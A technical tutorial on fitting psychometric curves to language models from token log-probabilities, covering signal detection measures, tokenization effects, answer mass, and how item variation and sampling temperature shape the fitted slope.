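# Fitting psychometric functions to language models from token log-probabilities

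## Psychometric curves, decision variables and next-token probabilities

A psychometric function is a curve that relates the strength of a stimulus to the probability of a particular response. Such curves are used in psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how sensations and judgments depend on physical quantities, and researchers have fitted them since at least Gustav Fechner's work of 1860. In experiments with people, the data are a long series of binary choices, such as yes or no. A large language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next in a text. When the text ends in a question with two permitted answers, the model's probabilities for those answers are therefore the kind of number that psychologists estimate by counting people's choices.

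### A two-choice experiment on a person

In one experiment from *The relationship between numerosity perception and mathematics ability in adults*, a person saw two clouds of dots side by side for a quarter of a second and pressed a key to report which had more dots. Throughout a block of trials, the right cloud had 11 dots, while the left cloud had 6, 7, 9, 11, 14, 17 or 22. Each of these seven levels appeared in 16 of the 112 trials. For each level, the experimenter calculates the share of trials on which the person chose the left cloud. Plotted against the number of dots in the left cloud, these shares typically form an S-shaped curve that rises from close to 0 to close to 1.

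The psychometric function is a smooth curve through those shares. Prins and Kingdom (2018), in *Applying the Model-Comparison Approach to Test Specific Research Hypotheses in Psychophysical Research*, give its common form:

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x)

Here x is the stimulus strength, ψ(x) is the probability of the response, and F is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A frequent choice for F is the logistic function,

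F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x − α))),

in which α fixes where the curve sits and β fixes how steeply it climbs. The other two parameters set the floor and the ceiling, so that ψ runs from γ up to 1 − λ.

At x = α the logistic function equals one half. If the floor is as far from 0 as the ceiling is from 1, ψ also equals one half there, and α is the point of subjective equality (PSE), the stimulus value at which the two responses are equally probable. *Symmetry as a grouping cue for numerosity perception* defines the PSE in dot experiments as the number of test dots at which people call the test cloud more numerous half the time. Against a reference of 11, a PSE of 12 would mean that the left cloud needs one extra dot to seem equally numerous. If those distances differ, α differs slightly from the PSE. With γ = 0.02 and λ = 0.10, for example, ψ(α) is 0.46, and the PSE is a little higher than α.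 The difference matters in practice because some researchers fit the floor and ceiling separately, as *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* does for rats choosing between left and right.

The slope has its simplest meaning on the log-odds scale. The odds of a response are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, and the natural logarithm of the odds is the log-odds, measured in nats. With γ and λ at zero, the logistic curve becomes a straight line on that scale:

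log[ψ(x) / (1 − ψ(x))] = β(x − α)

A slope of 0.5 nats per dot means that each additional dot multiplies the odds of choosing the left cloud by about 1.65.

The name "guess rate" for γ comes from detection tasks, in which a person says which of two displays contains a faint pattern. Someone who sees nothing still picks the right display half the time, so γ is 0.5. *The Weibull Family of Psychometric Functions*, part of the documentation for Prins and Kingdom's Palamedes Toolbox for Matlab, works through an example with 100 trials at each of five contrasts and 58, 62, 78, 85 and 95 correct answers. With γ at 0.5 and λ at 0.01, the fitted curve reaches 74.5% correct, halfway between its floor and its ceiling, at a contrast of about 0.040. In detection tasks like this one, α is a threshold that measures how detectable the pattern is. In a left-or-right task, α measures bias toward one side,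 and β reflects detectability.

The lapse rate λ is the share of responses that miss the correct answer even when the stimulus is very strong. Treutwein and Strasburger, in *Fitting the psychometric function*, note that researchers attribute these misses to equipment failures or lapses of attention. Prins and Kingdom give the example of a hypothetical observer who sees two vertical lines, one above the other, and reports whether the bottom one is shifted left or right. They set γ = λ = 0.02 because a lapse in a left-or-right task can cause a wrong answer at either end of the scale. They fix this value because an experiment of that size (five offsets, 50 trials each) provides very little information about it. The same difficulty arises when fitting curves to language models.

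### Sensitivity and criterion

The curve describes how often a person chooses each response, but it does not explain why the same stimulus draws different responses on different occasions. Signal detection theory offers an explanation. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) presents a version for a choice between stimuli A and B, in which each presentation produces a noisy measurement inside the observer, called the decision variable. Over repeated presentations, the measurements for each stimulus form a bell-shaped distribution, and the two distributions overlap. The observer compares each measurement with a threshold, called the criterion, and answers according to the side on which it falls.

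Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give a numerical example of a yes/no task, in which some trials contain a signal and others only noise. The decision variable has a mean of 0 on noise trials and 2 on signal trials, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. The observer says yes whenever the variable exceeds 0.5, which happens on 93.32% of signal trials (the hit rate, H) and 30.85% of noise trials (the false-alarm rate, FA).

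An experimenter sees only the two rates and has to work backwards. The function z, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, turns a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations: z(0.9332) = 1.5 and z(0.3085) = −0.5. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA) = 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.0

c = −½(z(H) + z(FA)) = −½(1.5 − 0.5) = −0.5

Sensitivity, d′, measures the distance between the two means in units of the distributions' spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the means. Here the threshold is 0.5 and the midpoint is 1, so c is −0.5. A negative value indicates a bias toward yes.

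Suppose the same observer becomes more cautious and moves the threshold to the midpoint. Hits fall to 84.13% and false alarms to 15.87%. With equal numbers of signal and noise trials, accuracy rises from about 81% to 84% because c has changed to 0, even though d′ is still 2.0 and the observer is no better at telling signal from noise. Raw accuracy therefore depends on both sensitivity and bias. d′ and c measure them separately only if both distributions are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov point out that the experimenter cannot test this with yes/no data alone and needs graded ratings.

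The two frameworks connect when the stimulus varies in strength. Let a stimulus of strength x produce a decision variable kx plus normal noise with standard deviation 1, and let the observer answer "A" when the result exceeds a threshold θ. The probability of "A" is then Φ(kx − θ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is a psychometric function with PSE θ/k and steepness k. Changing θ shifts the curve sideways. Noisier evidence (a smaller k in units of the noise) flattens the curve and, if θ is not zero, also moves the PSE away from zero, because kx then equals θ at a larger magnitude of x. For two stimuli placed symmetrically around zero and Δx apart, d′ = kΔx and c = θ, so PSE = Δx · c/d′.

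A similar relation appears in data from language models. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models whether using a particular tool was wise in a given situation, scored the evidence for Yes from −3 to +3, and fitted a logistic curve to each model's rate of Yes answers. The score at which the curve crossed one half had a correlation of 0.999 with c/d′. When comparing the PSEs of two models, it is therefore worth comparing their slopes too.

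### From logits to answer log-odds

A language model first splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then runs one computation through all its layers, a forward pass, and produces a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1. In the notation of Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, the probability of token i is

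p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, the number by which the logits are divided before sampling. A program that generates text draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. A high temperature evens them out and makes the draw more random, whereas a temperature close to zero puts nearly all the probability on the token with the largest logit, which amounts to the greedy choice.

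The sum in the denominator is the normaliser. It depends on every token in the vocabulary, including thousands that have nothing to do with the question. For a comparison of two answers it drops out. Taking logarithms,

log p_A = z_A / T − log Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

log p_B = z_B / T − log Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

and subtracting the second line from the first leaves

log p_A − log p_B = (z_A − z_B) / T.

The answer log-odds is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers. If each answer is a single token, this equals the difference between their logits at temperature 1, so researchers can calculate it from either log-probabilities or logits. At any other temperature T, the log-odds is the logit difference divided by T. For example, a logit difference of 0.6 gives log-odds of 0.3 at T = 2 and 1.2 at T = 0.5. Any slope fitted to the log-odds is also divided by T.

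Studies have used both log-probability differences and logit differences. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models in German whether a person or an AI had written a text, and used log P("KI") − log P("Mensch") as the decision variable, where "KI" means AI and "Mensch" means human. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, subtracted one answer's logit from the other's. The sign of the difference shows which answer the model favours, and its size shows how strongly.

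To get from the log-odds L back to a probability, one applies the logistic function again:

P(A, given that the answer is A or B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−L))

The condition in brackets is needed because the model usually gives some probability to other tokens. If A has probability 0.613 and B has 0.337, the answer mass (the total on the two permitted answers) is 0.95. The log-odds are 0.60, and the probability of A within the pair is 0.613/0.95, or about 0.65.

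### The two jars

For example, a prompt could state how many beans are in two jars, ask which jar holds more, and request the answer A or B. Jar B always holds 100 beans. Jar A holds 80, 90, 100, 110 or 120, and the stimulus strength x is the number of beans in A minus the number in B. For each version of the prompt, one forward pass gives the answer log-odds at the position where the answer would begin. The values below are invented. A capable model would probably be far more certain on such a simple question, but less extreme values show the whole curve.

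| Beans in jar A | Stimulus strength x | Answer log-odds (nats) | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | −20 | −2.4 | 0.083 |
| 90 | −10 | −1.4 | 0.198 |
| 100 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.401 |
| 110 | +10 | +0.6 | 0.646 |
| 120 | +20 | +1.6 | 0.832 |

The log-odds lie on the straight line L = 0.1(x − 4), so the probabilities lie on a logistic curve with a slope of 0.1 nats per bean and a PSE of +4. The two answers are equally likely when jar A has 104 beans and jar B has 100. Adding another 11 beans to A (ln 3 divided by 0.1) raises the probability of A to 75%. With equal jars, the model gives B about 60%, and we can't tell from the table alone whether this comes from the letter B, its place as the second option, or the way the model handles the two numbers. Each row is also only one item, meaning one concrete prompt. Jars of 60 and 50 coins would make another item with the same x of +10, but it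 could have different log-odds.

Real models can fail to produce such a curve. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), a Mistral model answered questions of the form "Which is larger, 47 or 83?" with 50.0% accuracy, because its answers followed the position of the options. In the jar task, a model that always picks the same position has a flat curve and no PSE. Kumaran and colleagues did obtain orderly curves on visual tasks, by counting a model's choices over many different images, much as one would with a person. In one of these tasks, Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight model that also reads images, had a PSE displaced by about 0.08 of the study's size unit, and the fitted probability of one of the two responses was only about 12.5% at true equality.

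### One forward pass in place of many choices

Estimating a person's response probability by counting responses takes many trials. At a fixed stimulus level the responses follow a binomial distribution, as Treutwein and Strasburger describe, so if the true probability is 0.65, 50 trials estimate it with a standard error of about 0.07. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes roughly 2,300 trials at that level alone. In the jar task, a single forward pass returns 0.646 for its item with no sampling error. People also change during an experiment, although the standard analysis assumes that they do not. Prins and Kingdom mention an observer who avoids "left" after a run of lefts and one who grows careless toward the end. A model that receives each prompt afresh carries nothing over from earlier prompts.

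It is harder to say whether the 0.646 means what 65 choices out of 100 would mean in a person. A person's choices vary because the same two clouds of dots produce a different internal measurement, the decision variable, each time. Kumaran and colleagues point out that the models they study lack this variation, since identical inputs give identical logits. Sampling the answer to the 110-bean prompt a thousand times would give A about 646 times (ignoring tokens other than A and B), but all the randomness would come from the sampling, after the model had finished computing.

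It is therefore unclear how a model's answer log-odds relate to the observer's hidden measurement. Stanislaw and Todorov give an example of a decision variable that anyone can inspect, in which a psychologist diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder whenever a child's checklist score reaches 10. The score is the decision variable because the psychologist uses it as one. A model's answer log-odds are just as easy to inspect, but their role is less certain. Cacioli calls his own use of signal detection theory "functional, not literal". He uses it to break performance into components, without making claims about how a model processes a question. Kumaran and colleagues do consider what the logit difference represents, and distinguish two possibilities. It may rise and fall with an underlying decision variable that carries the evidence relevant to the task. Or it may be a heuristic score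 that is affected by irrelevant features of the prompt, or weighs the relevant ones differently from an ideal observer. Either could produce the smooth curve through the five points of the jar task.

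## Scoring an answer whose words are split into tokens

In the two-jar example, each answer was a single token, so one subtraction gave the answer log-odds. Scoring usually takes more work with a real tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The letter A exists as several tokens, an answer word can span more than one token, and the tokenizer also splits the numbers that set the stimulus strength. Researchers have to handle these problems before they can reduce an item to one number, and some of their choices shift the fitted curve.

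### Adding up the spellings

Many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it. In Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and "D" with a space in front is token 423, so the model computes a separate logit for each. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two kinds of token in 15 models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 fields. In one version, the prompt ended with "Answer:" and a space, and the score came from the bare letters. In the other, the prompt ended at the colon, and the score came from the letters with a space attached.

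The second version gave higher accuracy in every model. The gain was at most 2.5 percentage points on MMLU but exceeded 11 points for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag. Switching to the second version also changed the leader on MMLU from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B. The effect on calibration is more worrying for curve fitting, because it shows that the position of a space affects the probabilities themselves as well as the top choice. In Gemma 3 4B, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 7.4 to 1.7 points. When the options had numbers instead of letters, the two versions gave identical results in Llama 3.1 8B, because its tokenizer makes the space before a digit a separate token.

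If the prompt ends at the colon, the model can answer with or without a leading space, so it is safer to add the probabilities of the different forms before taking the logarithm. Suppose a model gives 0.50 to "True" with a leading space, 0.10 to "True" without one and 0.05 to "true" in lower case, against 0.30 and 0.01 for "False" with and without the space. The log-odds are ln(0.50/0.30) = 0.51 from the most probable form of each answer and ln(0.65/0.31) = 0.74 from the sums. If summing adds the same 0.23 nats at every stimulus strength, the curve moves sideways by 0.23 divided by the slope, which is 2.3 beans at the jar task's slope of 0.1. If the balance between spellings varies with the stimulus, the slope changes as well.

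### The probability that the word ends

The tokens of an answer can also be the beginning of a longer word. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, use the sentence "She saw the mark", in which the token for "mark" could continue as "marker". GPT-style tokenizers mark where a word begins, usually with the leading space, and leave its end open until the next token arrives. The probability of the token "mark" therefore includes the probability of "marker". The correct formula for a word w is

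P(w | context) = P(tokens of w | context) × E(context, w) / E(context),

where E is the probability that the next token starts a new word or ends the text. The numerator removes the longer words. The denominator corrects for the chance that the previous word was not finished either. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the denominator is the same for both and cancels from the log-odds.

To score each answer, the researcher appends it to the prompt and runs the model once. This gives the probabilities of the answer's tokens and the distribution over the next token. If "KI" and "Mensch" each have a probability of 0.40, but the word ends there 99% of the time after "KI" and only 90% after "Mensch" (which could continue as "Menschen"), multiplying gives corrected probabilities of 0.396 and 0.360. The log-odds of "KI" over "Mensch" rise from 0 to about 0.10.

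The researcher must also decide what counts as the end of a word. A full stop, a line break or the end-of-turn marker often follows a one-word answer. Pimentel and Meister note that the set of word-starting tokens depends on whether punctuation counts as a boundary. A script that accepts only tokens with a leading space as the end of the previous word would treat "Mensch" followed by a full stop as unfinished, and could discard most of the answer's probability.

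The correction is often small. When Pimentel and Meister used it to repeat earlier studies of reading times with GPT-2 and Pythia models, the predictions improved slightly but consistently, and the original conclusions stood. They note in a footnote that a model also gives some probability to unusual ways of splitting the same word, such as into single letters, and that an exact calculation would add these probabilities too.

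### Answer mass

After these steps, each item has two probabilities, P(A) and P(B), whose sum is the answer mass. Dividing both by this sum (renormalising them) can give two items the same probabilities even when their answer masses are very different.

| | First item | Second item |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) | 0.6175 | 0.0325 |
| P(B) | 0.3325 | 0.0175 |
| Answer mass | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Probability of A within the pair | 0.65 | 0.65 |
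| Answer log-odds (nats) | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Log-odds if all other probability belonged to B | 0.48 | −3.39 |
| Log-odds if all other probability belonged to A | 0.70 | 4.03 |

In the second item, the model puts 95% of its probability on other tokens. Some may begin a refusal or a sentence such as "The jar with more beans is", and others may be different ways of expressing A or B. The last two rows give the worst cases, in which all the missing probability belongs to one answer. At a slope of 0.1 nats per bean, these extremes are about 2 beans apart for the first item and 74 beans apart for the second, which is nearly twice the whole range of the experiment. The figure of 0.65 is calculated from two small probabilities in the tail of the distribution, and *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) notes that the softmax is poorly calibrated there.

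Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, turned this reasoning into a test. The missing probability cannot change which answer comes out on top as long as

1 − answer mass < P(top answer) − P(second answer).

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", "puddle" would reach only 0.45. In the table, the first item passes because its remaining probability of 0.05 is smaller than the gap of 0.285, while the second fails because 0.95 is larger than 0.015. The calculation assumes that no permitted answer is the beginning of another, since the same probability would then count twice.

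A curve fitted to the answer log-odds is renormalised automatically, because the answer mass cancels in the ratio. Fitting the raw P(A) gives a different curve. If the answer mass in the jar task is 0.80 for every item, P(A) can never exceed 0.80, and a fit with a free ceiling would give a lapse rate of 0.20 even though the model may never give the wrong jar the higher probability. P(A) also reaches 0.5 only where A's share of the pair is 0.625, at log-odds of 0.51, so the apparent PSE rises from +4 beans to about +9. It is usually better to renormalise and to plot the answer mass separately against stimulus strength. The mass could easily dip near equality, where the PSE is estimated, because the model might put probability on "equal" or "neither" there.

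Listing the permitted answers in the prompt raises the answer mass, but it does not make the model use the question. On MMLU, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that listing the options without the question raised the average mass from 0% to 67%. Adding the question increased the mass by only about 3 percentage points and accuracy by about 12. For two older models without instruction training, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, the prompt format with the lowest answer mass gave the best accuracy. A high answer mass therefore shows only that the model has adopted the answer format, though a low one is still a good reason to distrust an item.

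### A worked protocol

Laubrock's authorship study, described earlier, combines most of these steps to compute the log-odds of "KI" against "Mensch". The plain prompt ends with "Antwort:" (German for "Answer:"), so the next word should be the answer. For post-trained models that would begin with a block of reasoning, Laubrock supplied an empty, closed block. For each answer, he summed the probabilities of the forms with and without a leading space and applied Pimentel and Meister's word-end correction. He ran each text through two prompts, one for each order of the options, and used the average of the two log-odds as its decision variable.

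Laubrock also recorded the answer mass, which is the total probability the model placed on the two answers, and excluded a condition from the statistical comparisons if it was below 30%. The Gemma 3 base models had answer masses of 18% and 25% when they judged negated statements true or false. He at first left them out of his search for where post-training had changed those answers, but later included them in one analysis as a stated exception. One OLMo 3 model was almost exactly at the limit in the authorship task, and he noted that its result should be read with caution.

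The 30% limit is a convention. At an answer mass of 0.30 and a within-pair probability of 0.65, the gap between the answers is 0.09 and the missing probability is 0.70, so the item is far from passing the test of Wiegreffe and colleagues. The limit also applies to a whole condition, so single texts within it can have a much lower mass. Laubrock also checked a stricter limit. Across all 18 comparisons between a base model and its post-trained version, post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average. In the nine comparisons where both models placed at least half of their probability on the answers, the drop was 0.31, but the confidence interval now just included zero. The main estimate therefore depended little on the limit, though the stricter one excluded half of the comparisons. For a psychometric curve, I would be stricter and check the mass item by item, since one bad stimulus level can distort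 the whole fit.

### Answers of several tokens

When an answer has several tokens, its log-probability is the sum over them, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

log P(y | prompt) = Σ_j log P(y_j | prompt, y_1, …, y_(j−1))

Every extra token adds a log-probability that is zero or negative, so long answers tend to score lower. Suppose one answer is a single token with probability 0.10, and the other has three tokens with probabilities 0.10, 0.6 and 0.8. The sums are −2.30 and −3.04, so the short answer scores higher by 0.73 nats. A common remedy, length normalisation, divides each sum by the number of tokens. The scores become −2.30 and −1.01, and the long answer is now higher by 1.29. Averaging favours answers whose later tokens are easy to predict from the first, as "pool" is after "whirl".

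Neither summing nor averaging token log-probabilities is reliably better. Holtzman and colleagues found that averaging raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on HellaSwag from 57.6% to 77.2%, but lowered it on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 73.5% to 67.0%. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) averages token log-probabilities in one of its analyses to reduce the effect of answer length.

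Averaging log-probabilities over an answer's tokens also affects the psychometric curve. If both answers have n tokens, averaging divides the slope by n but doesn't change the PSE. If the lengths differ, it weights the two answers unequally, and both the slope and the PSE can change. In either case, applying the logistic function to the difference between the averages no longer gives the probability of A. Summing each answer's token log-probabilities, and using answers with the same number of tokens, avoids these problems.

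Synonyms cause a different problem, which Holtzman and colleagues called surface form competition. Asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water, a model may give much of its probability to "bathtub". If the listed option is "whirlpool bath", that probability does not count toward it, and the wrong option "puddle" can score higher. Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". In a psychometric experiment with the same two answers and the same neutral phrase throughout, this subtracts the same constant from all the log-odds, so it can move the PSE but not change the slope.

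Wiegreffe and colleagues later found that this remedy always helped when the prompt did not list the options, but generally lowered accuracy for the strongest models they tested, which did best when the options were listed. With the options listed and two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' predictions. The models tested were of the GPT-3 generation, so the 5% figure may not hold for current ones.

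Single-token labels such as A and B remove the length problem and most of the competition. In the same study, a lettered list of options and one worked example brought the answer mass close to 100% in all six models. However, these labels introduce label bias, a preference for a letter regardless of what it stands for, and the first token can also differ from the answer the model goes on to write.

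### Numbers in the stimulus

The tokenizer also splits numbers in the question. In the jar task, the number of beans rises in equal steps from 80 to 120, but the model receives these numbers as tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early Llama models give every digit its own token, whereas newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a single token for every number of up to three digits. A Qwen model thus receives two tokens for 90 and three for 100. A newer Llama model receives one token for each, and the switch to more than one token comes between 999 and 1000. If the tokenizer groups digits from the left, 1000 becomes "100" and "0", so it starts with the same token as 100.

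Such a change can put a kink in the curve. Suppose that a third digit in jar A's number adds 0.6 nats in favour of A to the log-odds in the earlier table. The five values become −2.4, −1.4, 0.2, 1.2 and 2.2. The step from 90 to 100 beans now raises the log-odds by 1.6 nats, and every other step raises them by 1.0. A straight line fitted by least squares has a slope of 0.118 instead of 0.1, and its PSE is +0.3 beans instead of +4. Both parameters are wrong even though the fit looks good, with no point more than 0.25 nats from the line. The error shows up in the residuals, which jump from −0.18 at 90 beans to +0.24 at 100.

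A kink at 100 may come from decimal notation rather than the tokenizer. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), a study of digit-count boundaries in models, cites a 1981 experiment in which people's response times for comparing two-digit numbers jumped at the boundaries between decades. People have no tokenizer, so decimal notation alone can produce such effects. Comparing models helps separate the two explanations, although any two models also differ in other ways. A kink at 100 in a model with one token per digit but not in a model with three-digit tokens would suggest that tokenization is the cause, while a kink in both would suggest notation.

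The measurements so far suggest that tokenization has an effect but is not the main factor. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* found similar qualitative patterns in Qwen3, which splits numbers mostly digit by digit, and Olmo3, which mainly uses groups of three digits. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, the number of digits explained 8–15% of the variance in the distances between models' internal states for different numbers, while the logarithm of the number explained 55–63%. However, a boundary effect that is minor in the internal states could still be visible in the answers.

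The simplest control is to run the tokenizer over every stimulus before the experiment, record how it splits each number, and choose a range in which the pattern stays constant. For example, jars of 130 to 170 beans compared with a reference of 150 would work for both kinds of tokenizer. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, includes a measure of whether numbers of the same length are always split the same way, such as five digits into two and three. Units need the same check, because the tokenizers of Qwen3 and Olmo3 split the long forms of "mm" and "kg" into two tokens but keep most other unit names whole.

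Restricting the stimuli to single-token numbers is easy in some models and impossible in others. Of the 26 numbers between 1 and 1000 in the Weber's-law study, 25 were single tokens in Llama-3 and none were in Mistral. The study also averaged the internal states for each number over five carrier sentences, such as "The number [N] is a quantity". This averages out effects of the surrounding words, but not the effect of tokenization if the number is split the same way in every sentence. Varying the reference can reveal that effect. With 100 beans in jar B, jar A gains its third digit at x = 0, and with 120 beans it does so at x = −20. A kink in the curve that shifts with the reference in this way comes from how the number is written. If the kink stays at the same x, it comes from the comparison.

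## Where variability comes from when the model is deterministic

In people, the curve rises gradually because the internal evidence varies from trial to trial. A language model that receives the same prompt twice computes essentially the same logits, but its choices at a given stimulus strength can still vary for two reasons. The program may draw the answer token at random from the model's probabilities, and different items of that strength may have different log-odds.

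Differences between items can look like random choice when replies are pooled. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had models play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Foster wrote 12 versions of each prompt, with different letters for the two actions and both listing orders, and collected 40 replies per version. In the game with the most balanced payoffs, Gemma 4 31B reasoned step by step and then chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Each action came first in half of the versions, so each action's pooled share was exactly one half, even though the model never varied its choice within a version. When three open-weight models answered without reasoning first, Foster's tests rejected the hypothesis that all 12 versions had the same choice probability in 35 of 36 cases.

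### Three curves from the same log-odds

Suppose that the answer log-odds of an item are

L = a(x − τ) + ε

Here a is the slope, τ is the PSE of an average item, and ε is the item's own deviation. The deviation is the same every time the model receives that item, but it varies across items, normally distributed with standard deviation σ. In the jar task, the slope is 0.1 nats per bean, so a = 2 if x is measured in units of 20 beans. Let σ be 3 nats, because the items differ in their wording and in what the jars hold, and let the temperature T be 1.

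Take one item and change only the number of beans, so that ε stays fixed. Sampling the answer many times at temperature T gives A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−L/T)),

which is a logistic curve in x with slope a/T, or 2 in this case. Its PSE is τ − ε/a and belongs to this item alone. Across items, the PSEs have a standard deviation of σ/a, which is 1.5 units or 30 beans.

Now take many items at each stimulus strength and record only the greedy choice. An item gives A whenever L is above zero, which means whenever ε > −a(x − τ). The share of such items is

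Φ(a(x − τ)/σ),

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. The temperature has dropped out, since dividing all the logits by the same number does not change which answer is on top. The steepness is a/σ = 0.67 in normal units. A logistic function with 1.7 times that slope has nearly the same shape, so the equivalent logistic slope is about 1.13. This is the signal detection model from the beginning, with differences between items in place of noise inside the observer.

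A researcher can also average P(A) over the items at each stimulus strength. To find this curve, replace the logistic function with its normal approximation, P(A) ≈ Φ(L/(1.7T)). Averaging over a normally distributed ε adds the two variances:

mean P(A) ≈ Φ( a(x − τ) / √(1.7²T² + σ²) )

Converting back to logistic units gives a slope of

a / √(T² + σ²/1.7²) = a / √(T² + 0.346σ²),

or 2/√4.11, which is about 0.99. Drawing one random answer from each of many items estimates the same curve, with the added error of sampled frequencies. The formula also contains the other two cases. If σ is zero, it reduces to a/T, and if T approaches zero, it becomes the greedy slope of 1.7a/σ.

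| What the researcher records | Slope | Slope at a = 2, σ = 3, T = 1 | Beans from the PSE to 75% A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers to one item | a/T | 2 | 11 |
| Greedy choices across items | about 1.7a/σ | 1.13 | 20 |
| Mean probability across items | about a/√(T² + 0.346σ²) | 0.99 | 23 |

The 23 beans in the last row come from numerical integration (the approximation gives 22). All three rows describe one model with one set of log-odds. A reader who found a threshold of 11 beans in one publication and 23 in another might wrongly conclude that the first came from a model that discriminates twice as finely. To interpret a published slope or threshold, a reader needs to know which curve was fitted, what the items were like, and the temperature if responses were sampled or probabilities were averaged.

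σ depends on the researcher's choice of prompts as well as on the model. If a more varied set of items doubles σ to 6, the greedy slope falls to 0.57 and the slope of the mean probability to 0.55, while the slope for a single item remains 2. The lower slopes are appropriate for measuring how reliably a model will judge new jars, because differences between items then count as error. Measuring how strongly the number of beans affects the answer requires the single-item slope, a. With log-probabilities, a straight-line fit of L against x over all items gives both a (the slope) and σ (the standard deviation of the residuals).

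The deviations need not be normally distributed, either. Suppose ε is +3 in prompts that list jar A first and −3 in prompts that list it second. The greedy curve is then a staircase that stays at zero, jumps to one half, remains there for 60 beans and jumps to one. A logistic function fitted to a few points on that staircase could still have a reasonable-looking slope, even though no single item has a gradual curve. Plotting the log-odds of the individual items would reveal the two groups.

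### External noise and repeated stimuli

Psychologists face the same problem with people, whose responses vary both because the stimuli differ, which is called external noise, and because the observer is noisy. In a random-dot motion display, for example, the share of dots moving together sets the stimulus strength, but the positions of the dots change on every trial. Kumaran and colleagues followed the design of these displays when they used many images per stimulus level.

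A double-pass experiment separates internal noise from external noise. The observer completes a series of trials and then repeats it, usually without knowing, with the same random noise in each stimulus. Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, write the decision variable as D = E + I. The external part E comes from the stimulus and is the same on both passes, while the internal part I is new each time. The experimenter can calculate the ratio of internal to external noise from the proportion of correct responses and the proportion of repeated trials with the same response. Murray and colleagues simulated ratios of 0, 1 and 2 to span the range typical of people.

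For a language model, ε takes the place of external noise and random sampling takes the place of internal noise. If the researcher records greedy choices, the two passes always agree and the ratio of internal to external noise is zero. If the answers are sampled, an item whose probability of A is p gets the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². In the example above, two sampled passes over items at x = τ would agree 77% of the time, compared with 50% if the items did not differ. The noise ratio in that example is about 1.7T/σ, or 0.57.

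Token probabilities make the second pass unnecessary. The law of total variance, which *Brittlebench* (2026) uses to split model results into parts for items, prompt changes and repeated runs, has a simple form when there are two answers:

p̄(1 − p̄) = mean of p(1 − p) + variance of p,

where p̄ is the mean probability across items. The first term on the right is the variance from sampling and the second is the variance from items. At x = τ the total is 0.25, of which sampling contributes 0.115 and items 0.135. One sampled answer per item shows only the total, because a 50% share of A always has a variance of 0.25.

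When only sampled text is available, the researcher has to vary the two sources separately. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) did this by running one wording with 10 random seeds and then 30 wordings at temperature 0. *Brittlebench* ran each prompt only once and could not estimate the variation between runs, so its figure for prompt sensitivity is an upper limit. The distinction also affects how many items and samples to use, since repeated sampling averages out only the sampling variation. At x = τ, 20 items with 100 samples each give a mean with a standard error of about 0.08, while 100 items sampled once each give 0.05 with a twentieth of the answers. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds that averaging over items, wordings and repeats does not remove the effect of the temperature, which the design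 fixes.

The double-pass results are a reason to doubt that sampling at temperature 1 is a more human way to run a model than greedy choice. Murray and colleagues tested posterior probability matching, the theory that an observer who thinks A is 70% likely to be correct chooses A 70% of the time. A model with accurate probabilities does this when its answers are sampled at temperature 1. The alternative is that the observer always chooses the more likely answer, as in greedy choice, and is inconsistent because the evidence is noisy.

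The two observers differ most when the task is hard. A matching observer with no internal noise would appear to have a noise ratio of 0.93 at 75% correct and 1.89 at 58% correct, because it chooses almost at random when it is unsure. Three practised people, who each completed almost 10,000 trials of telling black blobs from white ones in visual noise, had roughly constant ratios over this range, which rules out matching for them. The results for 21 unpractised people contradicted matching without internal noise, but not matching with some internal noise.

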